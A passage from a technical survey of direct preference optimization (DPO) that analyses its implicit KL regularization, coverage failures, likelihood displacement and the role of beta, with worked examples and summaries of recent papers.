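The term in $\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$ falls as the margins grow, so minimizing it favors the preferred responses. The term in $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$, which Tang and colleagues call offline regularization, is smallest when every margin is zero, so minimizing it favors staying at the reference policy. This quadratic term is the only part of the expansion that resembles a KL penalty, and it is an average over the dataset's pairs.

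The penalty is weak while margins are small. For a single pair, the first term raises the margin with a gradient of magnitude $\beta/2$, and the penalty lowers it with a gradient of magnitude $\beta^2\Delta/4$, which is the first gradient multiplied by $\beta\Delta/2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty's gradient is 5% of the first term's at a margin of 1 nat and 50% at 10 nats. The two cancel at a margin of $2/\beta$, or 20 nats.

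Completing the square turns the expansion into $\frac{\beta^2}{8}(\Delta - 2/\beta)^2$ plus a constant. Up to scale and that constant, this is the IPO loss from the previous section with a regularization coefficient of $\beta/4$. Near the reference policy, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore behaves like IPO with a coefficient of 0.025.

The approximation is accurate only when $\beta$ times the margin $\Delta$ is small. At $\beta\Delta = 1$, the expansion gives 0.318 and the true loss is 0.313. At $\beta\Delta = 4$, the expansion has returned to 0.69, its value at zero margin, while the true loss has fallen to 0.02. The error also changes which margin minimizes the loss. When a share $p$ of annotators prefers $y_w$, the expansion is lowest at a margin of $2(2p-1)/\beta$.

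| Annotators who agree | Target from the expansion, beta 0.1 | Target from the full loss, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 10 | 11 |
| 90% | 16 | 22 |
| 100% | 20 | infinite |

The squared penalty is thus a fair description of DPO for closely contested pairs and a poor one for pairs with unanimous labels.

### The KL gradient as a squared penalty

The KL divergence turns out to have a similar form. Since the KL is the average of the log-ratio $\ell(y)$ over the model's own responses, changing the parameters changes both the log-ratios and how often each response occurs. The gradient therefore has two parts:

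$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The second part is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. In the first part, $\ell(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the gradient of $\frac{1}{2}\ell(y)^2$, since the reference policy is frozen. Hence

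$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\ell(y)^2\Big]$$

If we sample responses from the current model, hold them fixed, and take a gradient step to reduce their squared log-ratios, the step is on average in the direction of gradient descent on the KL divergence. This identity holds only for responses from the current model, so each step needs new samples.

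In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) proved a closely related result for approximate statistical inference. They showed that the gradient of half the variance of the log-ratio equals the KL gradient if the samples stay fixed during differentiation.

The identity holds for gradients but not for values. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the KL divergence even though its gradient is unbiased. The more obvious choice, the average log-ratio, estimates the KL divergence correctly, but differentiating it on fixed samples gives a gradient that averages zero. When Tang and Munos tried to reduce the KL divergence with this gradient in a small test problem, the divergence rose.

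The DPO penalty and the KL gradient therefore both involve a squared departure from the reference policy, but the KL gradient averages it over responses sampled from the current policy, while DPO averages it over responses in the dataset.

### Pairs, single responses and a factor of 2

Tang and colleagues write both penalties with one symbol, $\rho_\theta$, which they define as the margin of a pair. Their formula for the KL gradient, however, averages over single responses, for which the matching quantity is the log-ratio. The formula is correct for log-ratios. For pairs it is off by a factor of 2. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent samples from the current model, then

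$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2)\big)^2\Big] = 2\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Each response contributes one copy of the KL gradient, and the cross terms vanish because the samples are independent, so the total factor is 2. The appendix to *Generalized Preference Optimization* gets a factor of 1 because it introduces an extra $\frac{1}{2}$ when differentiating the square. Richter and colleagues' result confirms the factor of 2, since they need only half the variance to obtain the KL gradient, and half the average squared difference between two independent samples is the full variance.

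The factor matters when one asks what KL coefficient the DPO penalty stands for. Suppose that both responses in every pair come fresh from the current model, that annotators follow the unit-scale Bradley-Terry model, and that reward differences are small. Annotators then favor $y_1$ over $y_2$ by a net share of votes of about $\frac{1}{2}(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, which makes the gradient of the average margin equal to the gradient of expected reward. Using the factor of 2 for the penalty, the gradient of the expanded DPO loss is

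$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

A gradient descent step on this loss is an ascent step on the RLHF objective with lambda equal to beta, which agrees with the derivation of DPO. With the factor as printed, the KL coefficient would be half of beta.

Ordinary DPO violates the assumption that the pairs are freshly sampled from the current model. If the reference policy generated the dataset, the assumption holds at the first step, but every margin is then zero and neither penalty has any gradient. As training changes the model, the fixed pairs represent its output less and less well. If other models wrote the responses, as with the Olmo 3 data, the assumption fails from the start, and because the preferred and rejected responses come from different models, they are not independent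 samples from one distribution either.

Although the two penalties share a symbol, they also respond to different changes in the model. If tuning makes both responses in a pair 100 times as likely, each log-ratio is 4.6, and a penalty on single responses would be about 10.6 for each. The pair penalty would be zero because the margin is zero. When the responses are sampled from the model itself, this difference disappears from the average gradient, since the probabilities of all responses must add up to one and cannot all rise together. A dataset covers only some of the possible responses, so their probabilities can all rise at the expense of the rest, or all fall as the model shifts probability to text outside the data.

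*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a version of the IPO loss in which the weight on each squared term explicitly includes the probabilities of sampling the two responses during data collection. If each response is sampled 1% of the time, the pair gets a weight on the order of 1 in 10,000, no matter how often the tuned model generates those responses.

### What happens at larger margins

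The losses in the family behave quite differently beyond the range of the expansion. The table gives $-f'(u)$ at several values of $u = \beta\Delta$. The upward force on the margin is $\beta$ times this number, so a negative number means that the loss pulls the margin back down.

| Loss | $f(u)$ | $u=-3$ | $u=0$ | $u=2$ | $u=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
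| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | 20 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.018 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{u})^2$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0,1-u)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | $\max(0,1-u)^2$ | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(u-1)^2$ | 8 | 2 | −2 | −6 |

The logistic, exponential and Savage losses push the margin up at every value, with a force that shrinks but never reaches zero. The two hinge losses stop pushing at $u = 1$. Past that point, the squared loss pulls the margin back, more strongly the further it has gone. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026), which studies these losses for training classifiers to rank examples, proves that the squared and squared-hinge gradients differ only in this pull on pairs past the target.

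Tang and colleagues argue that the vanishing gradient of the logistic loss still amounts to regularization. It does slow the growth of the margin. If a single margin changes in proportion to the loss gradient and the learning rate is fixed, going from $\beta\Delta = 3$ to $\beta\Delta = 6$ takes about 17 times as many steps as going from 0 to 3. But with enough steps, the margin will exceed any given value unless conflicting votes hold it back.

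The losses also differ on pairs with a negative margin, where training has shifted the model toward the rejected response. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares how the losses grow on these pairs. The logistic loss grows linearly, like the hinge loss, while the squared losses grow quadratically. As the margin becomes more negative, the logistic loss's gradient with respect to the margin levels off at a magnitude of beta, so here too the squared penalty describes DPO only near a margin of zero.

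Tang and colleagues tested the family of losses on the three-response problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had used to criticize DPO. In the dataset, the first response always beats the other two and the second always beats the third. The reference policy gives all three the same probability. With beta set to 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses drove the policy to choose the first response every time, while the other three losses kept it closer to the reference. The policy that exactly minimizes the squared loss in the table gives the first response a probability of 56%.

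They add that real preferences are almost never unanimous, and that the logistic loss works reasonably well in practice. The first point helps little with datasets that have one label per pair, because those labels are always unanimous.

They advise choosing beta according to the loss, since the logistic loss needs a larger beta than the squared loss for the same amount of regularization. The shape of the loss at larger margins appears to matter more than its curvature at zero. Under their scaling of the squared loss, the curvature at zero suggests a factor of 2, but it cannot fully explain the difference. The exponential loss has the same ratio of curvature to slope at zero as the squared loss, yet in their experiments at large beta its KL divergence resembled that of the logistic loss.

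### A penalty with minima far from the reference

The KL divergence and the squared penalty are both zero when the model equals the reference policy, but reducing one does not always reduce the other. Tang and colleagues built a counterexample in which the reference policy is a distribution over numbers with three humps, centered at −0.8, 0 and 0.8 and holding 30%, 40% and 30% of the probability. The tuned policy is the same distribution shifted by an adjustable amount $c$. The data come from three narrower humps at random positions between −1 and 1. Both penalties reach zero at $c = 0$, but the squared penalty has other minima, some at values of $c$ far from zero.

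A shift of 0.8 shows how such a minimum can arise. It puts the tuned policy's humps at 0, 0.8 and 1.6. Suppose that the data lie close to 0 and 0.8, in equal numbers. Both policies have humps at these two places, and only the heights differ. The log-ratio is $\log(0.3/0.4) = -0.29$ near 0 and $+0.29$ near 0.8, so half the average squared margin is only about 0.08. Changing $c$ slightly in either direction raises this penalty, so gradient descent on the penalty alone would stay at this point. Meanwhile, 30% of the tuned policy's output falls around 1.6, where the reference policy almost never produces output. The log-ratio there averages about 32 nats, which brings the KL divergence to 9.6 nats.

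This toy example has only one adjustable number, and Tang and colleagues describe its settings as fairly ad hoc, although they needed no more than five random simulations to find a counterexample. It also leaves out the preference term. A real run starts at the reference policy, where the penalty and the KL agree, and moves away only because of that term. The example rules out arguments that rely on the penalty and the KL sharing a global minimum, but whether the two diverge in language model training has to be measured.

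### The penalty and the KL divergence in training runs

Tang and colleagues ran that test on summarization. They trained 700-million-parameter language models at several values of beta on a public dataset of human judgments about summaries. During training they recorded half the average squared log-ratio difference on the dataset, and the KL divergence on samples from the model. The experiment they describe most fully used the squared loss.

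The squared penalty and the KL divergence rose together near the start of training and at large values of beta. At small values of beta, the squared penalty grew quickly and its relation to the KL divergence became hard to see. The other losses followed a similar pattern, although the logistic loss produced slightly larger swings in the KL divergence than most.

Even where the penalty and the KL divergence moved together, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32 nats. Tang and colleagues describe this as an order of magnitude more variation in the KL. That is true in absolute terms, but both rose about a hundredfold, so the result is better read as a KL divergence roughly ten times the penalty throughout the range.

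When the model is close to the reference policy, we can calculate what that ratio would be if the data came from the model itself. The KL divergence is then about half the variance of the log-ratio, so the penalty would be about twice the KL divergence on pairs and about equal to it on single responses. The two penalties share a symbol, and the plot could show either. A KL divergence ten times the penalty is therefore 10 to 20 times what the dataset's summaries would suggest. The model had moved much further from the reference policy on its own summaries than on those in the dataset.

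Training always begins at the reference policy, where the two penalties agree, so Tang and colleagues think that limiting the KL divergence through an offline loss is "possible though maybe more challenging." They warn that a small change in the penalty can come with a much larger change in the KL divergence, which could make training unstable. They add that other settings, such as the learning rate, may reduce the problem. Their measurements are more than two years old and cover one task and fairly small models.

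A more recent paper on DPO, published by Kruzhilov in August 2026, recorded margins and KL divergence in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. It studied how beta affects training speed and did not repeat the earlier experiment, but some of its runs allow a rough check. The DPO loss depends only on $\beta\Delta$, so if two runs reach the same loss and one has half the beta, its margins should be about twice as large and its squared margins four times as large. If the KL divergence followed the squared margins, it would also be four times as large, or nine times as large at a third of the beta.

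| Dataset and model | Beta in the two runs | KL ratio if it followed squared margins | KL ratio measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 4 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 4 | 10 to 13 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 9 | 6.2 to 8.0 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 9 | 1.8 to 3.1 |

The UltraFeedback runs come fairly close. The HelpSteer3 ratio is less reliable than it looks, because the divergence in the run with the larger beta was under 0.01 nats per token and one early estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. The calculation is weakest for the HH-RLHF runs, because their losses did not match closely.

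The average margin, which many training tools log, is a worse guide to the KL divergence than the average squared margin. In another set of Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs, models trained at beta 0.001 and 0.04 ended with similar average margins on held-out pairs, 28.1 and 29.4 nats, but their KL divergences were 0.353 and 0.130 nats per token. The first model had a longer tail of extreme margins, with one pair in twenty above 177 nats compared with 106 for the second, and squaring gives such pairs more weight. The tail does not fully determine the KL divergence either. A model trained at beta 0.02 had the same 177-nat threshold as the first and a higher average margin of 45.4 nats, but a lower KL divergence of 0.290. Kruzhilov reports that margins and KL divergence rose and fell together over a wide range of beta, but declines to fit a general law connecting them.

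## How the divergence can grow without limit when the data miss some responses

Margins depend only on the responses in the dataset, so a model can keep them unchanged while its KL divergence grows. An example with three responses is enough to show that this growth has no limit.

Suppose the reference policy produces responses A and B each almost half the time, and C one time in a million. Annotators compared only A and B, and 73% preferred A. At beta 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin between A and B is 1, which here makes A 2.7 times as likely as B. Every policy in the table has that margin.

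| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.582 | 0.11 |
| 0.724 | 0.266 | 0.01 | 0.582 | 0.19 |
| 0.658 | 0.242 | 0.1 | 0.582 | 1.16 |
| 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.5 | 0.582 | 6.3 |
| 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.9 | 0.582 | 12.1 |

Every row reaches the lowest possible loss on these votes, 0.582, so minimizing the loss does not favor any row over another. Raising beta does not limit the divergence either. At beta 10 the target margin shrinks to 0.1, but a policy that produces C 90% of the time can meet it and still be 12.1 nats from the reference.

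The KL-penalized objective does distinguish between these policies. At lambda 1, producing C 90% of the time is optimal only if C's reward exceeds A's by 15.6. For comparison, a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the votes. The data contain no evidence for such a high reward because nobody compared C with anything.

### Coverage and the existence of a bad minimizer

Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove general results of this kind. They assume that the dataset's responses come from the reference policy and ask how well that policy has to cover the responses a tuned model might produce. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

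$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

Since a policy may put all its probability on one response, this condition holds exactly when the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. A weaker condition, local coverage, limits the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

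They also assume that DPO has learned well on the data it had. The implicit reward may differ from the true reward, but the squared error, averaged over responses from the reference policy, is at most a small number $\varepsilon$. Their proposition is that whenever global coverage fails, some policy meets this accuracy requirement and still has an infinite KL divergence. The proof uses three responses again:

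1. Let the reference policy give C a probability of exactly zero. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ then also gives C zero, so its probabilities for A and B add up to 1.
2. Choose a policy whose implicit reward is too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on both A and B, using the normalizing constant of $\pi^*$. The average squared error is exactly $\varepsilon$, which the assumption allows.
3. Solving for the probabilities gives $\pi(A) = \pi^*(A)\,e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the same for B. Together they hold only $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ of the total.
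4. The rest has to go to C. The reference policy never produces C, so the log-ratio there is infinite, and so is the KL divergence.

With an error $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of 0.01 and a beta of 0.1, C receives 9.5% of the probability. The divergence is infinite only because the reference policy in step 1 gives C a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were one in a million, and the true reward gap between A and B were 1, the same error would add only about 0.9 nats.

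The DPO loss fixes only the differences between rewards, so it allows much worse divergence than the accuracy assumption, which also fixes their level. Song and colleagues make this assumption to show that DPO can fail even with that advantage.

A second proposition, about the forward KL, covers responses that the reference policy produces with small but nonzero probability. Suppose all true rewards are equal, the reference policy produces one response once in 10,000 tries, and the implicit reward is 10 too high on that response and exact everywhere else. The average squared error is 0.01. But at beta 0.1, the error multiplies the rare response's odds by $e^{100}$, so the model produces almost nothing else. The forward KL is about 91 nats and the reverse KL about 9.2. The error barely affects an average over reference samples because the response is rare, but the optimal policy magnifies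 it exponentially.

Global coverage is also sufficient, and when it holds, the DPO policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so any shortfall must come from reward errors on responses that it or the true optimal policy produces. The data limit those errors only on responses from the reference policy, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ bounds how many times larger the average error can be under the other two policies. For a language model, this factor is too large for the bound to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a reference probability of $10^{-500}$ or less, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{500}$.

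### Why RLHF with bounded rewards has a limit

Song and colleagues contrast this with RLHF that uses a separate reward model $\hat r$ whose scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The KL divergence of the optimal policy is then at most $2R'/\lambda$, whatever the data leave out. The proof takes three lines:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)] - \log Z$$

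$$\log Z = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r(y)]$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r(y)]\Big) \;\le\; \frac{2R'}{\lambda}$$

The first line substitutes the closed-form policy into the definition of the KL divergence. The second uses Jensen's inequality (the log of an average is at least the average of the logs). The third combines them. The published proof takes both averages over the tuned policy in its last line, which would make the bound zero. The second average should be over the reference policy.

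The closed form assumes that reinforcement learning has solved the problem exactly, which PPO does not do. But the third line still holds if the trained policy scores at least as well on the true penalized objective as the reference policy, where training starts. The trained policy's expected reward minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence is then at least the reference policy's expected reward, and rearranging this inequality gives the third line.

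The assumption that rewards are bounded matters more. It is realistic for RLHF, where developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, but DPO's implicit reward has no built-in upper bound. This is why Song and colleagues propose adding a KL penalty on freshly sampled responses to the DPO loss.

The bound is loose at the coefficients people use. With scores between −2 and 2 and a lambda of 0.1, the limit is 40 nats. If the reward model gave A −1, B −2 and, by mistake, C 2, the optimal policy would produce C almost every time and diverge from the reference by 13.8 nats. RLHF also has to extrapolate to responses that nobody compared, and its reward model can be wrong about them, but lambda still limits the divergence when that happens. At a lambda of 10, the same scores allow at most 0.4 nats, while a DPO beta of 10 leaves the 12.1-nat policy among the minimizers.

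From this bound, Song and colleagues prove that RLHF performs well with only local coverage, within a KL radius of $2R'/\lambda$. The constant in that result can also be enormous. They show that a policy at divergence $\epsilon$ can assign a response a probability $p$ that is up to roughly $e^{\epsilon/p}$ times its reference probability. At 40 nats and a probability of one half, that factor exceeds $10^{34}$. So the theorem separates the two methods in principle, but it is little help in predicting how a particular PPO run will turn out.

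### Which minimizer training reaches

A language model's softmax output gives every response some probability, so a real KL divergence is never infinite. In the three-response example, it cannot exceed 13.8 nats, the log of a million. The limit is much higher for text, and the earlier 100-token example reached 69 nats.

A more serious objection is that the proposition shows only that a bad policy exists among the accurate ones, and gradient descent may never reach it. In the opening example it does not, provided that each response has its own adjustable score, or logit. Each step on an A–B pair raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Training from the reference policy ends with A's logit up by 0.5, B's down by 0.5, C's probability still about one in a million, and a KL divergence of 0.11 nats.

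The outcome is worse when annotators prefer something the reference policy seldom writes. Suppose the policy produces A 98.99% of the time, B 0.01% and C 1%, and 75% of annotators prefer B to A. At beta 0.1 the target margin is 11 nats, so B's logit rises by 5.5 and A's falls by 5.5. C's probability rises from 1% to 26% even though its logit doesn't change, because A loses most of its probability and B started too low to absorb all of it.

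In a neural network, C's logit moves as well, because the responses share parameters. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents A, B and C by the feature pairs (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the two features. The reference policy gives each response a third of the probability, and the data compare only A and B. Suppose B's reward is 4.5 higher than A's. C lies as far beyond B as B lies beyond A, so the model extrapolates that C's reward is another 4.5 higher. At beta 1 it ends with A at 0.01%, B at 1.1% and C at 98.9%. (The rewards printed in the paper make C the worst of the three, but the argument needs them reversed.) B's probability falls from 33% to 1.1% even though the data favor it over A. If C really is the best response, this fall is desirable and RLHF would do the same. But the data don't include C, so the resulting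 policy would be the same if C were terrible.

Their simulations show both outcomes. With 100 responses described by 16 features and comparisons among only 50 of the responses, DPO and online reinforcement learning both lowered the probability of preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. With 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the 250 unseen responses, whether they were good or bad. Plain gradient descent on separate logits could not raise that average from a uniform starting policy, so the second result must depend on other details of the setup.

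*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives a more favorable guarantee. A policy with nearly minimal loss is close to the optimal one if the data cover the responses that the optimal policy produces, even if they do not cover those of every possible policy. The guarantee also assumes that log-probabilities are bounded and that the network can represent the optimum. The paper treats early stopping as one way to restrict the policies that training can reach.

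In the opening example, their result requires the data to include C occasionally. If pairs were sampled from the reference policy, only about two in a million would contain C. Even if C lost all of those comparisons, a policy that produced C 90% of the time would have an average loss only about 0.00003 above the minimum. A dataset with 100,000 pairs for this prompt would probably not contain C. The guarantee holds as the data grow without limit, but real datasets usually have one or a few pairs per prompt.

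### Falling probabilities for preferred responses

Probability can be seen moving out of the dataset in ordinary training runs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for runs in which the log-probabilities of the preferred responses fall even as the loss steadily decreases. The margin can still grow, as long as the log-probabilities of the rejected responses fall faster. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports sharp declines for both preferred and rejected responses on held-out test data, so the effect extends beyond the training pairs.

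One gradient step is enough to produce it. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses with respect to the network's parameters. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives the change in the preferred response's log-probability, to first order, as

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\, c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the margin grows. The first term is the direct push upward. The second is a side effect of pushing down the rejected response, and it is often positive because the two responses answer the same prompt in overlapping vocabulary. The preferred response falls whenever the side effect is larger, which can happen only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 3 and their product is 1.5. In units of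 $\eta c$, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 0.5, the rejected one's falls by 7.5, and the margin rises by 7.

Displacement is therefore more likely when the preferred and rejected responses are similar, and *DPO-Shift* identifies this similarity as an important cause. *Unintentional Unalignment* shows that displacement can also occur without long, overlapping texts, by producing it with a single prompt and one-token responses.

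A response can also lose probability because it wins less often than the model predicts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a small DPO step raises a response's likelihood when its true win rate is higher than the current policy implies, and lowers it when the true rate is lower. For example, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons loses probability if the policy implies 70%.

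Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer a different account. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two response probabilities themselves and find that the gradient for the rejected response exceeds the gradient for the preferred one by the ratio

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_l)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_w)}\right| = \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

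As the rejected response becomes rarer, the ratio grows without limit. Some researchers conclude that DPO increasingly suppresses rejected responses, loses control over preferred ones, and lets the freed probability spread to unseen responses.

The ratio is correct, but it depends on the variable used for differentiation. Training changes logits, and a tiny probability responds very little to a change in its logit. Differentiating with respect to log-probabilities gives gradients of equal size for the two responses at every stage. The appendix to *3D-Properties* similarly notes that gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale. The formula from *Gradient-Gated DPO* is a better guide to the effect of a training step because it includes the interaction through shared parameters.

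The experiments by Yan and colleagues are more persuasive than the ratio. They trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible responses each, of which four appeared in the data as preferred, four as rejected, and two not at all. The preferred responses gained probability at first and later lost it, and the unseen responses gained what the preferred and rejected responses had lost. The effect was mild when the network initially gave all the dataset's responses a high probability. The experiment reuses the same pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, and Yan and colleagues say it exaggerates what happens in a real run, which usually makes one pass over the data.

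They then trained two language models on mathematics problems, using four sources of pairs, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The table gives the share of answers in which both the reasoning and the result were correct.

| Preferred responses from | Rejected responses from | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
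| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs from the Baichuan model itself gave the best results at both sizes, and the rejected responses in those pairs lost probability most slowly. When both responses came from outside sources, the 33-billion-parameter model did almost as well, but the smaller model did worst. These figures measure quality, so they are only indirect evidence that coverage matters.

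Some researchers have argued that the decline is inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes the argument, which rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\ell(y)] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

If preferred responses are distributed like samples from the reference policy, their average log-ratio has to be negative after any change to the model. Song and colleagues object that it is more natural to assume that both responses in a pair come from the reference policy. Then only the average over both kinds has to be negative, so the log-ratios of preferred responses can rise while those of rejected ones fall further. In the earlier two-response example at beta 1, the log-ratios were 0.38 and −0.62. Their average is −0.12, the negative of the forward KL of 0.12 nats.

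Under the identity, a falling log-probability measures the forward KL, but the reverse KL depends on where the lost probability goes. Yan and colleagues describe it as dispersing to unseen responses, while *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes a "squeezing effect", in which it collects on the response that is already most likely under the model. If a response's probability rises from 20% to nearly 100%, the reverse KL is about 1.6 nats. If it starts at one in a million instead, the reverse KL is about 13.8 nats, even though the dataset's responses could lose the same amount of probability in both cases.

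*Unintentional Unalignment* similarly classifies displacement by the quality of the responses that gain probability. It calls displacement benign when these responses are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic when they are much worse, such as when they mean the opposite.

### When the reference policy favors the rejected response

Coverage concerns responses that are missing from the data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence can also fail on the recorded pairs. They claim that DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if every pair satisfies

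$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\,\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

When a pair violates this condition, the reference policy favors the rejected response so strongly that the RLHF-optimal policy still gives it the higher probability. Yang and colleagues say that DPO then optimizes an advantage relative to the reference policy instead.

Suppose a reference policy favors the rejected response by 100 to 1, but 75% of annotators prefer the other response. At beta 1, the RLHF optimum multiplies the preferred response's odds by 3 and still favors the rejected response by 33 to 1. The average DPO loss over the annotators' votes is lowest at a margin of 1.1 nats, which gives the same odds, so the two optima agree even though the condition fails. At beta 0.1, the factor is 59,049, and both optima favor the preferred response by about 590 to 1.

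Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they take DPO's optimum to be an infinite margin. The optimal margin is infinite only when labels are unanimous. If it were always infinite, the two optima would differ on every pair with a finite reward gap, including pairs that satisfy their condition. They accept in their appendix that the substitution central to DPO's derivation is valid whichever response the optimal policy prefers. Their condition therefore tests whether the shared optimum ranks a pair as annotators do, not whether the optimum is shared.

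It is still informative as a test of quality, though hard to interpret for text. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at beta 0.1, they find that 45.5% of the pairs in a standard preference dataset violate the condition. The reference policy's log-probability differences have a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the average correction from the reward is 0.20 nats. Response length could account for much of that spread, since 100 extra tokens with an average probability of 0.6 lower a response's log-probability by 51 nats, however good it is. The average correction implies a reward gap of 0.02, on which annotators would split 50.5 to 49.5 under the unit-scale Bradley-Terry model, which suggests the reward scores were on a different scale.

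They also made reference models worse by training them on rejected responses, using 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. Starting from these models, DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, while their own variant, which trains for larger margins, had 24% to 28%. This shows that a poor reference policy harms DPO and that pushing further from it can help. A KL penalty toward the same reference would also hold RLHF back, but they did not run RLHF from these models to compare.

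## How beta, learning rate and training length set the divergence reached

The DPO loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling as the margin grows, so the margin a run reaches depends on how much each step raises it and how many steps the run takes. Beta affects the size of each increase in two opposite ways, and the usual account, that a smaller beta lets the model move further, describes only one of them.

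### Beta as a multiplier on the gradient

Differentiating the DPO loss with respect to the margin gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The logistic factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the chance, according to the current model, that an annotator would have picked the rejected response. It is ½ at the start of training and shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. A smaller beta makes it shrink more slowly, as the usual account describes. But beta also multiplies the whole gradient, so a smaller beta scales the gradient down.

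A smaller beta allows larger margins but takes longer to produce them. At a margin of zero, the gradient that raises the margin has a magnitude of 0.05 for a beta of 0.1, ten times the 0.005 for a beta of 0.01. The two gradients are equal at a margin of about 31 nats. At 50 nats their magnitudes are 0.0007 and 0.0038, so the gradient for the smaller beta is more than five times as large.

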